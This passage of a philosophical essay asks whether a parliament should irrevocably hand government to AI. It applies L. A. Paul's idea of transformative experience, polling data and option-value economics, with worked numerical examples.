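Kauppinen gives an example of how little revelation might matter. He supposes that finding out what it is like to be a parent is worth 10 to him, and that never finding out what it is like to stay childless is worth −5, so the revelation that comes with having a child is worth 5 overall. By the same reasoning in reverse, the revelation that comes with staying childless is worth −5. But being a parent might be worth anything from −100 to 100, and remaining childless anything from 20 to 60. He leaves the probabilities blank, since on Paul's view nobody knows them, and concludes that he can't choose rationally on this basis.

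Assigning values to the unknowns does little to strengthen the case for choosing for revelation. If every value in each range were equally likely, parenthood would average 0 and childlessness 40, and the totals would be 5 and 35. The table even overstates the value of revelation, in Paul's favour, because it counts each discovery twice, as a gain for one option and a loss for the other. Comparing the options already accounts for the loss, so revelation should favour parenthood by 5, not 10. With these figures, revelation would change the decision only if the two lives were otherwise almost equally good.

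Kauppinen invented the figures, and some people want to discover things much more than he does. Ulusoy's thesis opens with someone wondering whether to join a spaceship crew that will leave Earth to search for new planets. A volunteer might think the discovery worth her life. If rationality demands only consistent preferences, she can rationally go. Kauppinen requires preferences to track what is actually valuable, and by that standard he thinks it irrational to value knowing what a life is like above one's future happiness. That seems too strict for the volunteer, who may contribute knowledge that outlasts her, but it is easier to accept when all a person would gain is knowing what something is like.

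Villiger and de Vries (2025), in *Breaking Up Rationally*, give revelatory value a smaller role. They describe five steps for deciding whether to leave a long-term partner, and mean them for other transformative choices too. A person moves to the next step only if the previous one hasn't settled the matter:

1. She asks whether moral values decide it.
2. She tries to imagine the outcome roughly, from similar things that have happened to her.
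3. She consults people who have been through it, or clear-cut studies of them.
4. She divides the decision into smaller ones, the first of which shouldn't be transformative. A couple might take a break before deciding whether to separate.
5. She asks whether she wants to find out.

This is probably the most sympathetic treatment the proposal has had from a critic, and it fits the weak version that McQueen attributes to Paul. But the order of the steps is awkward for the parliament, because curiosity would decide only when the parliament knew least about what it was risking, which is when the unknown is most likely to outweigh curiosity. Moral values may well decide the matter at the first step, since the parliament is responsible for people who would bear the consequences. If they don't, the parliament could still divide the decision, perhaps by letting AI systems set one part of the budget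 for a fixed term. It would reach the fifth step, where curiosity decides, only if it couldn't do this and had no evidence from its own history or anyone else's.

Revelatory value is a better reason for a choice when the unknown can't do much damage. It can reasonably tip someone towards trying an unfamiliar fruit or spending a year abroad, and it might tip a country towards an experiment with AI government that it could soon end. For an irrevocable step, it would be one consideration among many, and probably a minor one. Bykvist remarks that "I chose to join the war because I wanted to know how it felt" would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. A minister who gave that reason for handing her country over to AI would sound worse, because she would be imposing the experience on everyone else in the country.

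## Can one person's wish to discover decide for everyone?

Paul's prospective parent and would-be vampire are each choosing a life for themselves. In the Edge talk, Paul presented the problem as one people face as individuals and set morality aside as outside her expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves a gap even in everyday cases, because someone who has a child or marries to discover what it is like may not be thinking of the child or the spouse. The entry adds that Paul might answer that this is a moral objection, and that it applies equally to anyone who chooses out of self-interest. That answer may be enough for the prospective parent, but it doesn't help a parliament, whose job is to decide for other people.

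Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, extend Paul's account to groups. They argue that households, companies and whole societies can also have transformative experiences, which raise much the same questions as a person's do. But they add that the answers may differ, so an approach that suits one person or a small group may not suit a large one.

### Who would find out?

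Sebo and Paul allow that a group may not have conscious experiences as a person does, but it does have beliefs, values and preferences, which it forms by endorsing statements or by acting as if it held them. A company's preferences may change when it hires someone or adopts a new policy. By that standard, AI rule could certainly change a country. After thirty years, the country's laws and budgets might be based on priorities that today's parliament would reject.

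That covers only the personal part of a transformative experience. If a country has no experience of its own, only the people in it can learn what AI rule is like, and they won't all learn the same thing. The political scientist Peter Allen suggests Brexit as an example of what Eric Schliesser calls "collective transformative experiences". British voters had little idea what leaving the European Union would be like until they went through it, and it changed the country's identity in ways that were unclear beforehand. That seems right, but presumably leaving was different for a trawler owner than for a Polish nurse in Leeds, and many other people hardly noticed it. It is hard to see what leaving could have been like for Britain beyond what it was like for the people in it.

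The parliament's question of whether "we" want to find out therefore has no single answer. Each citizen would learn what it was like for her but would have to rely on reports for everyone else, and on Paul's view reports can't convey what an experience is like. A minister might still be curious about the country as a whole, including its wars, its incomes and how many people say they are content, but she could satisfy that curiosity by reading about another country that had delegated first.

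### Adding up curiosity

If only people can make the discovery, the parliament has to build R out of what it is worth to each of them. Read the country's figures as averages over its citizens. Suppose that 30% badly want to find out and value it at 60, while the other 70% don't care. Then R is

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 0 = 18,

and delegation is worth −10 + 18 = +8. The parliament should delegate, although for seven citizens in ten the step is worth −10. A referendum would go the other way if everyone voted by her own figure.

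Zero may also be the wrong number for many of the 70%. A citizen who refuses because she wants to go on being who she is has more than a lack of curiosity. If the 70% put finding out at −15, R becomes

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (−15) = 7.5,

and delegation is worth −2.5. So the result can depend on whether the parliament asks people how much they would like *not* to find out.

It isn't clear that anyone can add such numbers up. The Encyclopedia describes a related proposal by Richard Pettigrew for a single person whose preferences will change: combine the values of her past, present and future selves into one overall value, roughly as a society might combine the values of its members. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. That objection doesn't apply to a parliament, because its citizens are different people. She also objects that the method needs meaningful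 comparisons between what different selves value, and this problem is worse for a parliament. Nobody can check whether one citizen's 60 represents four times as much value as another's 15, and citizens who know that the parliament will add up their answers have a reason to exaggerate.

When a government builds a space telescope, it taxes people who have no interest in galaxies, and few would say that it wrongs them. But the telescope costs them a little money and leaves them with the same vote as before, while delegation would take away their part in steering the country and expose them to an even chance of the bad outcome. Medical research is probably a closer comparison. Thousands of people may volunteer for a drug trial, but their eagerness doesn't entitle the researchers to give the drug to someone who refuses.

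The Encyclopedia quotes Akhlaghi, who argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Citizens who want to live under AI rule might invoke that duty against a parliament that refuses. Each friend in the vampire case decided for himself, but these citizens can't live under an AI government unless their neighbours do too, so the parliament could respect their choice only by overriding other people's.

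The parliament owes citizens who give discovery no weight at least a case for delegation that they could accept. That case would have to appeal to things they do care about, such as peace or income. The parliament can't make it on the country's figures, because without R the sum is −10.

### What do people say they want?

Surveys give some idea of how citizens would answer, though they asked a different question. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey in which 60% of US adults thought AI should play no role at all in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Another 23% would give it a small role and 4% a big one. The sample was 5,023 people, according to New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025), a summary of the results. The word "role" is broad and could include a program that sorts letters from voters.

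Another pollster asked a blunter question and found more support. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. If AI continues to improve, 41% would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% would oppose it. Revising the Constitution so that an AI system could determine people's rights was less popular, with 36% in favour and 56% against.

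These figures don't show that American support for AI government grew between June and November. Rasmussen polled only younger voters, and introduced the question by saying that many Americans are unhappy with how effective their officials and politicians are, which gave respondents a reason to say yes. Still, four in ten is a lot of support for a proposal so similar to the parliament's.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs a recurring international survey on AI, asked people separately whether AI would decide well and whether it should decide. For the ninth round, it recruited 1,103 participants online from 69 countries. Most were under 35, and the organisation doesn't present them as a representative sample. Of these participants, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% said they would most like an AI to decide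 community matters for them. And 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even assuming it decides more accurately than humans. Many of these people seem to be like the human in Paul's example who believes the vampires but still chooses not to become one.

None of this measures R. Someone could have said yes to Rasmussen because they were fed up with Congress, without being at all curious, and a very curious person could have said no to Pew because they thought the risk too high. Pew did find that 21% of Americans were highly concerned that people will miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI, but that is a worry about losing benefits. YouGov (2026) came closer by letting US adults pick "curious" from a list of feelings about advances in AI, but a person can be curious about those advances without wanting an AI to govern them. To estimate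 R, a pollster would have to ask something like how much people would give up to find out what AI rule is like if they knew it would be neither better nor worse than human government. The pollster would also have to say that the choice was irreversible, which none of these questions did.

### The people born afterwards

The people who would live under AI rule longest haven't been born yet, so no poll can include them, and they would also discover the least. Mary learned something from seeing red only because she had spent her life without it. A daughter born outside the black-and-white room would know what red looks like just as well, but it would never have surprised her. Someone born twenty years after the handover would be like the daughter. She would know AI rule as people know any society they grow up in. It wouldn't have changed her values, because it would have helped form them. The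 Encyclopedia notes that whether an experience is transformative may vary from person to person, and here it would depend on when the person was born.

If the parliament had voted no, she would have learned what that society was like instead, so for her R is close to zero. R could be higher if AI rule kept changing so fast that every generation lived through something new, but human government with very capable AI might change just as fast.

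The first generation also could not pass its discovery on to later generations. Its members could write memoirs, but if people could learn what a life is like from memoirs, nobody would need to delegate to find out.

This matters for the sum because the 100 and the −120 cover the whole future. R has to be an average over the same people. Suppose that ten generations of equal size live under AI rule, and that R is 18 for the first and 0 for the rest. Delegation is then worth

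−10 + 18/10 = −8.2.

Discovery would change the decision only if it were worth more than 100 to the average member of the first generation. The discovery counts for less the longer AI rule lasts.

A slow handover might weaken the contrast between before and after, even for that first generation. The Encyclopedia gives the example of love, where no single step is transformative, from the first smile to the first dinner. Yet after decades, someone looks back on a bond she could never have imagined. An older citizen might look back on the arrival of AI rule in the same way. A younger one, who grew up while the committee gradually stopped objecting, would have no clear "before" to compare it with.

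The loss of choice is spread unevenly across generations. The first generation chooses to give up its say over how the country is run, while later generations are born without one. Some of their members may be curious too. For a person raised under AI rule, self-government is the unknown, and Paul's argument gives her as good a reason to try it as it gave her great-grandparents to try AI rule, but she can't if the delegation is irrevocable.

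Sebo and Paul discuss how much weight to give preferences that a choice will itself create. One could act only on the preferences one has now, or give equal weight to those one expects to have. They also ask whether to count only the preferences that the chosen option would produce or also those that the alternatives would have produced, and warn that the narrower method can be biased. For example, if the parliament consults only the imagined grandchildren who grow up under AI rule, they will probably approve, since people often like the arrangements they were raised in. But grandchildren who grew up under human government would probably approve of it too.

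### Is it wrong to decide for one's successors?

All societies decide for their successors. They draw borders, write constitutions and choose the language schools teach in, and children grow up with the results without having agreed to them. Parents do the same. The Encyclopedia discusses parents of deaf children who have to decide about a cochlear implant, usually before the child is three. The implant and the hearing community it leads to will make the child a radically different person from the one she would have been in a deaf community. She is too young to be asked, and her parents can't avoid the decision by waiting until she can choose, because waiting also settles a good deal about how she grows up.

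Refusing to delegate to AI also decides for people who have no vote. If AI rule would have turned out well, later generations lose its benefits, which might have included the end of some wars. Sebo and Paul warn that excessive caution can lead people to limit a whole society's aims to the options they can already imagine and endorse. A parliament that acted only with its successors' consent could do little that lasted.

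A more radical defence of delegation uses Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Over a few decades, AI rule would change where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Someone born under it would probably never have existed otherwise. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that delegation harmed her. But this doesn't favour delegation, because the same reasoning applies to people born after a refusal to delegate. Delegation could also still be wrong even if it didn't harm her. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a parent chooses an embryo that will grow into a person with monthly migraines over one that would grow into a person without them, and this looks wrong even though the resulting person is glad to be alive. And a citizen can object to having no say in her government without claiming that she would have been better off under another one.

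The comparison with parents and constitutions shows that the parliament may make lasting decisions for people who can't consent, but it doesn't support making them out of curiosity. Parents who choose or refuse an implant are supposed to do so for the child's sake. If they said they mainly wanted to discover what raising a hearing child was like, most people would think they had misunderstood their role, even if the implant turned out well. Similarly, a parliament that delegated out of curiosity would be acting for the people who voted, while one that delegated because it saw no other way to prevent a war could give its successors a reason based on their own interests.

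Irrevocable delegation also binds later generations more than refusal does. A parliament that refuses AI rule normally leaves the next one free to accept it, and a constitution usually contains a procedure for amending it, though human government can also close off options.

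## What is it worth to be able to decide later?

If the parliament puts off delegation for a year, it may know more when it votes again. In the 1970s, economists began to work out what the freedom to decide later is worth. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government adds up a project's expected gains and losses and approves the project if the total is positive. This rule does little harm if the government can stop a mistaken project, or if it will never know more than it does today. But when a project is permanent and better information is coming, the rule leads the government to approve it too early.

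### Clearing a forest

The first case studied was wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose future value was still uncertain. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development somewhat. In *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, Dasgupta (2017) retells the argument with a forest that a government could clear for a mine.

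Clearing the forest brings a known net gain today, B. One period later, the government will find out what the standing forest is worth. With probability p the forest turns out to be precious, and having a mine there instead causes a loss of L in that period. Otherwise the mine is worth more than the trees. On average the mine is the better use, so a government that considers only averages will clear the forest at once if B is positive.

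A government that expects to learn should demand more. If the forest turns out to be ordinary, the government will clear it next period anyway, so clearing it early does no harm then. If the forest turns out to be precious, the government would have kept it, and clearing it early costs L. Leaving discounting aside, the government should therefore clear the forest today only if

B > p × L.

The right-hand side is the option value of conserving the forest. Today's gain has to exceed this value, whereas the usual requirement is only that the gain be positive.

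Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps more often than they should.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, put rough figures on a real case. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain region of Jalisco, Mexico, that is immune to several major corn viruses. Fisher and Hanemann imagined deciding whether to develop or preserve the land in 1976, the year before the discovery. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving it would bring any future benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value was still $0.328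 billion, so developing in 1976 made sense only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. They describe the example as partly hypothetical, but it shows that an option can be valuable even when the owner will probably never use it.

### Two periods for the parliament

The country's earlier figures each covered the whole future and added up to −10, so the parliament had reason to refuse whether or not it expected to learn anything. They therefore don't help us value the option to decide later. Waiting is more interesting when delegating now looks like a good idea.

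This example divides the future into two periods of equal length. Human rule is worth 0 in each. AI rule is worth 100 a period with probability 0.6 and −100 a period with probability 0.4, and its value is the same in both periods. Delegation is irrevocable, and a benefit in the second period counts as much as one in the first. The calculation omits R, the value of discovering what AI rule is like, for now. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrations, not estimates.

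The expected value of one period of AI rule is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20.

If the parliament delegates now, the country gets two such periods, worth 20 + 20 = 40.

If the country waits one period and learns nothing, it gets 0 for the first period and faces the same gamble in the second. Delegating then is worth 20, so the whole plan is worth 0 + 20 = 20. The only effect of waiting is that the country goes without AI rule for one period.

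Now suppose that the parliament waits and finds out the truth before the second period starts. If AI rule would be good, it delegates and gets 100. If AI rule would be bad, it keeps human government and gets 0. The plan is worth

0 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

Learning raises the value of waiting from 20 to 60. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, the expected gain from learning before an irreversible step, given that the parliament has not yet taken it. Since delegating now is worth 40, learning also makes waiting the better choice instead of delegating now.

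The 40 is the expected loss that a parliament avoids by learning. If it waited without learning, it would delegate in the second period and face a 0.4 chance of losing 100. This is the same p × L as in the forest example. Delegating now would gain the country 20 in the first period, which is less than 40, so the step fails Arrow and Fisher's test. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) treats the hurdle as a kind of tax on acting early. Its size is the expected loss in the cases where the decider would reverse the step if that were possible.

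*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because environmental economists already used "option value" for something else, which had to do with people's dislike of risk and could be positive or negative. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on disliking risk and is never negative.

### Choosing after the news

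Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, examined how the quasi-option value relates to the value of information. In his approach, the difference between the informed and the uninformed parliament is the order in which they do two things. Call the value of AI rule in the second period X, and remember that human rule is worth 0. Write E[…] for an expected value and max(…) for the larger of two numbers. Then

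quasi-option value = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X]).

In the first term, the parliament finds out X and then picks the better government. Averaging over what it might find out gives an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. In the second term, the parliament averages first and then picks. The average for delegating is 20, which is more than 0, so it delegates and expects 20.

The first term can never be smaller than the second, because a parliament that learns X can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The general result is known as Jensen's inequality. The two terms are equal if nothing the parliament could learn would change its mind. If bad AI rule were worth +10 a period instead of −100, the parliament would delegate whatever it found out, and the quasi-option value would be zero. Wide uncertainty is therefore not enough to make the quasi-option value positive. A citizen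 may badly want to know whether AI rule would be worth 10 or 100, but the answer would not change the decision.

Fisher and Hanemann point out that the 40 is the value of information conditional on waiting. Suppose that an institute offers the parliament an inquiry that will reveal the truth by the end of the first period. A parliament that has already decided to wait should pay up to 40 for the inquiry, since it raises the parliament's prospects from 20 to 60. A parliament that would otherwise delegate today should pay only up to 20, since its prospects rise from 40 to 60. That 20 is the value of information in the usual sense.

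### The firm that can wait

Economists have studied the same problem in firms' investment decisions. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300, and the textbook rule is to build.

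If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has gone up. That gives it an even chance of an $850 profit next year, and that chance is worth $386 today. The flexibility to wait is worth $86, the difference between this and the value of building now. Pindyck compares the opportunity to invest with a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't oblige her to. When the firm builds, it "kills" its option, so it should count the option's value as one of the costs of building.

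Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this way of thinking widely known with their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Their option value is the worth of the best plan when the decider can wait and learn, minus the worth of the best plan when it must choose now or never. For the parliament, the best plan with waiting is worth 60. If it had to choose between delegating now and never delegating, it would delegate and expect 40. The Dixit and Pindyck value is therefore

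60 − 40 = 20.

Suppose the company that supplies the AI systems insisted on an answer today, but the parliament could pay for an extension during which it would learn the truth. The parliament should pay up to 20 for that extension.

### Why 40 and 20 are both right

The two literatures used similar words for different quantities, and some researchers confused them. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit and Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a second part, the gain or loss from postponing without learning anything. For the parliament, postponing without learning turns 40 into 20, so the second part is −20. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 40 gives a Dixit and Pindyck value of 20.

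Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the clearest account of the difference. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, for someone who is going to wait. The Dixit and Pindyck value is the net value of waiting, for someone who is going to learn. The parliament's figures fit in a small table:

| The parliament's situation | Value if it delegates now | Value if it does not delegate now |
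|---|---|---|
| It must decide now or never | 40 | 0 |
| It can decide later but learns nothing | 40 | 20 |
| It can decide later and learns the truth | 40 | 60 |

Delegating now is worth 40 in every row because it is irrevocable and leaves nothing to decide later. The quasi-option value is 40, the rise from 20 to 60 in the right-hand column. The Dixit and Pindyck value is 20, the best number in the bottom row (60) minus the best number in the top row (40).

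The right-hand column also rises from 0 to 20. Traeger calls this increase the simple option value, which is what the parliament gains from being able to delegate later even if it learns nothing in the meantime.

Under the rule in *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), an earlier version of the same paper, the parliament should act now only if the net gain from acting exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Delegating now beats never delegating by 40, which is less than 40 + 20, so the parliament should wait, and it gains 20 by doing so. If it left out the simple option value, it would compare 40 with 40 and might wrongly conclude that delegating now and waiting are equally good. That comparison overlooks that a parliament that waits can still delegate later. With the Dixit and Pindyck value, the rule is simply to wait if the value is positive. Traeger thinks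 this rule is easier to use for making a decision, while the quasi-option value better explains what the decider is trading off.

The gap between the measures depends on the chance that AI rule is good. The next table varies only that chance.

| Chance that AI rule is good | Delegate now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
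| 0.4 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The measures agree in the first two rows, where an uninformed parliament has nothing to gain by delegating. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) trace much of the dispute to different assumptions about what an uninformed decider would do. Fisher implicitly assumed that it would hold back, while Mensink and Requate assumed that it would go ahead.

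In the last two rows, the parliament should delegate at once. The quasi-option value is still positive because learning would help a parliament that waited, but the help isn't worth losing a period of AI rule that will probably be good. The Dixit and Pindyck value is zero because the parliament wouldn't use the option to wait. The better choice changes at a chance of two in three, where delegating now and waiting to learn are both worth about 67. A parliament that ignored learning would delegate at any chance above one in two. At 60%, it would therefore delegate when it should wait, which is the mistake Henry described.

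The quasi-option value is highest when the odds are even. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) describes the same tent shape for financial options of this kind, which are worth most while the price could still go either way. The paper also computes both measures for the widget factory, with every price doubled as in Dixit and Pindyck's book. The quasi-option value is 227 and the Dixit and Pindyck value is 173.

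The Dixit and Pindyck value can also be larger than the quasi-option value. Suppose today's AI systems are so unready that delegating in the first period would bring an extra loss of 50, while delegating in the second would bring no extra loss. Delegating now is then worth −10. A parliament that had to decide now or never would refuse and get 0, whereas one that can wait and learn still gets 60. The Dixit and Pindyck value is therefore 60, while the quasi-option value is still 40. The extra 20 is the simple option value, which even a parliament that learned nothing would gain from being able to delegate once the systems were ready.

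The 2015 paper treats cases like this as refuting Hanemann's claim that the quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because the paper equates the value of information with the Dixit and Pindyck value, which assumes that an uninformed decider can't act later. Fisher and Hanemann's definition allows an uninformed decider to act later. An uninformed parliament would therefore wait and expect 20, so the information is worth 60 − 20 = 40, the same as the quasi-option value.

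The terminology is not settled. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, prefers to define the term as the gain from waiting over the better of acting now and never acting. By that definition, the parliament's quasi-option value would be 20. Here the term always means the 40.

### Is this only caution?

The parliament waits because it expects to do better by waiting, not because it is averse to risk. It is risk-neutral, so it treats a certain 40 as exactly as good as any gamble with an expected value of 40. It even prefers the gamble of delegating today, which has an expected value of 40, to human government, which has a value of 0.

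The firm in Pindyck's factory example could sell widgets in advance at a fixed price, so that its profit from building today would be $300 whatever happened to the market price. Even with all the risk removed, the firm should still wait, because waiting is worth $386.

A parliament that dislikes risk has an additional reason to wait. Delegating now leads to 200 or −200 over the two periods, while waiting to learn leads to 100 or 0. The contrast is strongest under maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes and so rules out delegation without learning. A parliament that follows maximin and is certain to learn the truth can wait at no risk, then delegate if it learns that the outcome would be good. Learning may be the only way to get a very cautious country to accept AI rule, so supporters of delegation also have a reason to want it.

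The sums also leave out any enjoyment the parliament gets from having the power to choose, so keeping the choice open has value in them only because it leads to better results. According to Dasgupta, Arrow later argued that the wish for freedom to choose can be derived entirely from utilitarianism, which judges actions by how well off they leave people. Many citizens would disagree, because they think people should govern themselves even if somebody else would do it slightly better. That conviction belongs in the value of human rule, which would then be above 0 in both periods. It would count against AI rule even if there were nothing left to learn.

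### What the 60 takes for granted

The value of waiting is hard to measure in practice, and it varies widely. The OECD chapter reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Another study asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that they wanted compensation for committing at once instead of taking another year to learn more, and that this compensation came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement on average. Nobody has comparable figures for AI rule, but the parliament can at least ask whether its situation is the kind in which waiting is valuable.

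Keeping a choice open carries a premium only if the step is irreversible. If Dasgupta's government could restore the forest at will, it would treat the two periods as separate decisions, and today's choice would depend only on today's gain. Similarly, if people could end bad AI rule after one period at no cost, the expected gain of 20 in the first period would be reason enough to delegate. Human government isn't always the flexible choice. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann 1986), the premium goes to whichever action keeps the future open. Its example is pollution that might permanently ruin a lake, where a government keeps its options by acting.

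The example also makes delegation all or nothing, although a parliament might hand over some departments and keep others. Hanemann warns that some of his conclusions need changing when a decider can develop any share of the land. Graham-Tomasi studied such a case, assuming that each further acre of developed or preserved land is worth less than the one before. Under that assumption, a decider who will learn the truth should develop no more in the first period than one who won't, and should develop less if the truth could make it wish it had developed less. By analogy, a parliament would start with a smaller irrevocable handover than it would otherwise choose.

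The example unrealistically favors delegating now in one way: its two periods are equally long, so half of everything at stake happens while the parliament waits. A real inquiry might take ten years, and AI rule might last for centuries. If the second period is nine times as long as the first, delegating now is worth 20 + 9 × 20 = 200, and waiting to learn is worth 9 × 60 = 540. A parliament that cares less about the future than about the present has less to gain from waiting. With two equal periods, it should delegate at once if it gives the second less than half the weight of the first. Waiting can also do harm, for example by allowing a war that AI rule would have prevented.

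Information also has to arrive while the parliament waits. Fisher remarks that learning and being able to postpone are each valuable only because of the other. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the Jalisco case, botanists' searches and breeders' experiments provided the knowledge, and Fisher and Hanemann call it a very important assumption that developing the land would not have done so. AI rule may be different because, on Paul's view, people can learn what a new life is like only by living it.

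Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the news. If the news is good, the offer must still be open. Pindyck mentions firms that can't wait because a patent is about to expire or a rival is about to take a market with room for only one firm. If the news is bad, the later parliament must be able and willing to refuse. By then its ministers may rely on AI advisers for most of their work, or its members may want different things from the parliament that decided to wait. If today's parliament expects its successor to delegate regardless of the evidence, waiting is worth 20 again, and on these figures today's parliament would do better to delegate now.

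## What can be learned about AI rule without living under it?

In the two-period example, waiting is worth 60 because the parliament finds out during the first period whether AI rule would be good. If Paul is right, the parliament can't learn what living under AI rule would be like by waiting.

Suppose everyone agreed that the AI systems would keep the peace, pay the pensions and never lie. The 100 and the −100 would then represent only whether people found life under AI rule good or bad. If Paul's premise is taken strictly, the parliament would learn nothing about that by waiting, so the economists' reason to wait would no longer apply. The quasi-option value would be zero, and delegating now, worth 40, would be better than waiting, worth 20.

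It doesn't follow that the parliament should delegate. The 40 depends on a 60% chance that people would like the life and on a value of 100 if they did. Under the same premise, the parliament has no grounds for either number. With a 40% chance, delegating now is worth −40. *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty* (1998) extends quasi-option value to people whose information is too imprecise for ordinary probabilities. Such a parliament might give a weight of 0.4 to good AI rule and 0.3 to bad, and leave the remaining 0.3 unassigned. The paper also finds a premium for preservation in this case, but defines it as the gain from being able to learn about the consequences of irreversible actions. If the parliament would learn nothing by waiting, that premium disappears as well.

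### How new would the life be?

People can work out in advance what some unfamiliar experiences will be like. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, a 2024 paper by Ongchoco, Davis, Paul and colleagues, compares seeing red for the first time with tasting an avocado-raspberry milkshake. Someone who knows avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can combine those memories to get a fair idea of the taste, but a colour-blind person has no comparable memories from which to imagine red.

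The paper measures this difference with a simulated agent that learns to get around a two-dimensional world and then moves either to a larger two-dimensional world or to a three-dimensional one. The researchers compare how much learning the agent needs to adapt with how much it would need if its earlier knowledge were useless. If the old knowledge gives no head start, they count the change as epistemically transformative. The difference is one of degree, since an agent may have to replace some of what it knows and only adjust the rest.

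Life under AI rule may be more like the milkshake than like seeing red, because people already know some of its parts. Many know what it is like to live under a government they can't vote out, to follow advice from a machine that is usually right, or to watch their job become unnecessary. By combining these experiences, a citizen could probably guess how it would feel to read that the AI systems had passed a budget. They would help her less in imagining a whole life in a country where no human decides anything important.

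Ongchoco and colleagues' measurement wouldn't show how well a citizen had guessed what living under AI rule would be like, because "knowledge" in their framework means knowing how to act to reach one's goals. She might learn within a week which AI office issues passports, even if she had no idea beforehand what being governed by AI would be like.

Even if the feel of AI rule remains entirely unknown, waiting can pay for other reasons. Let the 100 and −100 now stand for what people can judge from outside, which depends largely on whether the systems are honest, competent and stable. Let S be the subjective value of AI rule as before, but for one period, and suppose that waiting reveals nothing about it. The parliament can then use only its average guess. Delegating now is worth

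2 × (20 + S) = 40 + 2S,

and waiting to learn the truth about the systems is worth

0.6 × (100 + S) = 60 + 0.6S.

If S averages zero, waiting is still better than delegating now, by 60 to 40. Delegating now is better only if S averages more than about 14, and the parliament has no evidence that it does. So Paul's premise defeats the case for waiting only when the parliament's sole remaining doubt is about what living under AI rule would feel like. In practice, the parliament would also have plenty of doubts about the systems themselves.

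### How accurate does the news have to be?

No inquiry into those doubts would be perfect. Suppose that the parliament waits for a signal, such as the verdict of a testing institute, and that the signal is right with probability a whether AI rule would be good or bad. The parliament delegates only if the verdict is favourable. Good AI rule gets a favourable verdict with probability a, and bad AI rule gets one by mistake with probability 1 − a. The plan is worth

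0.6 × a × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − a) × 100 = 100a − 40.

With a perfect signal, waiting is worth 60, as before. Delegating now is worth 40. Waiting is therefore better only if a is more than 0.8, so an institute that was right three times in four would not be accurate enough.

| Accuracy a | Wait and follow the signal | Best plan once the parliament has waited | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
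| 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

In the first row, the signal is no better than a coin toss, so a parliament that has waited should ignore it and delegate anyway. At an accuracy of 0.6, an unfavourable verdict lowers the chance of good AI rule only to one in two. Such a verdict changes the decision only when accuracy is above 0.6.

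The required accuracy is 0.8 only if the wait lasts as long as everything that follows. If the second period is nine times as long as the first, delegating now is worth 200 and waiting is worth 9 × (100a − 40). Waiting is then the better choice if the signal is right more than about 62% of the time, so a parliament that gives weight to the long future can justify waiting even for fairly poor evidence.

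A single accuracy figure also hides a difference between two mistakes. Write h for the chance that a good system passes the institute's tests, and f for the chance that a bad one passes. Waiting is worth

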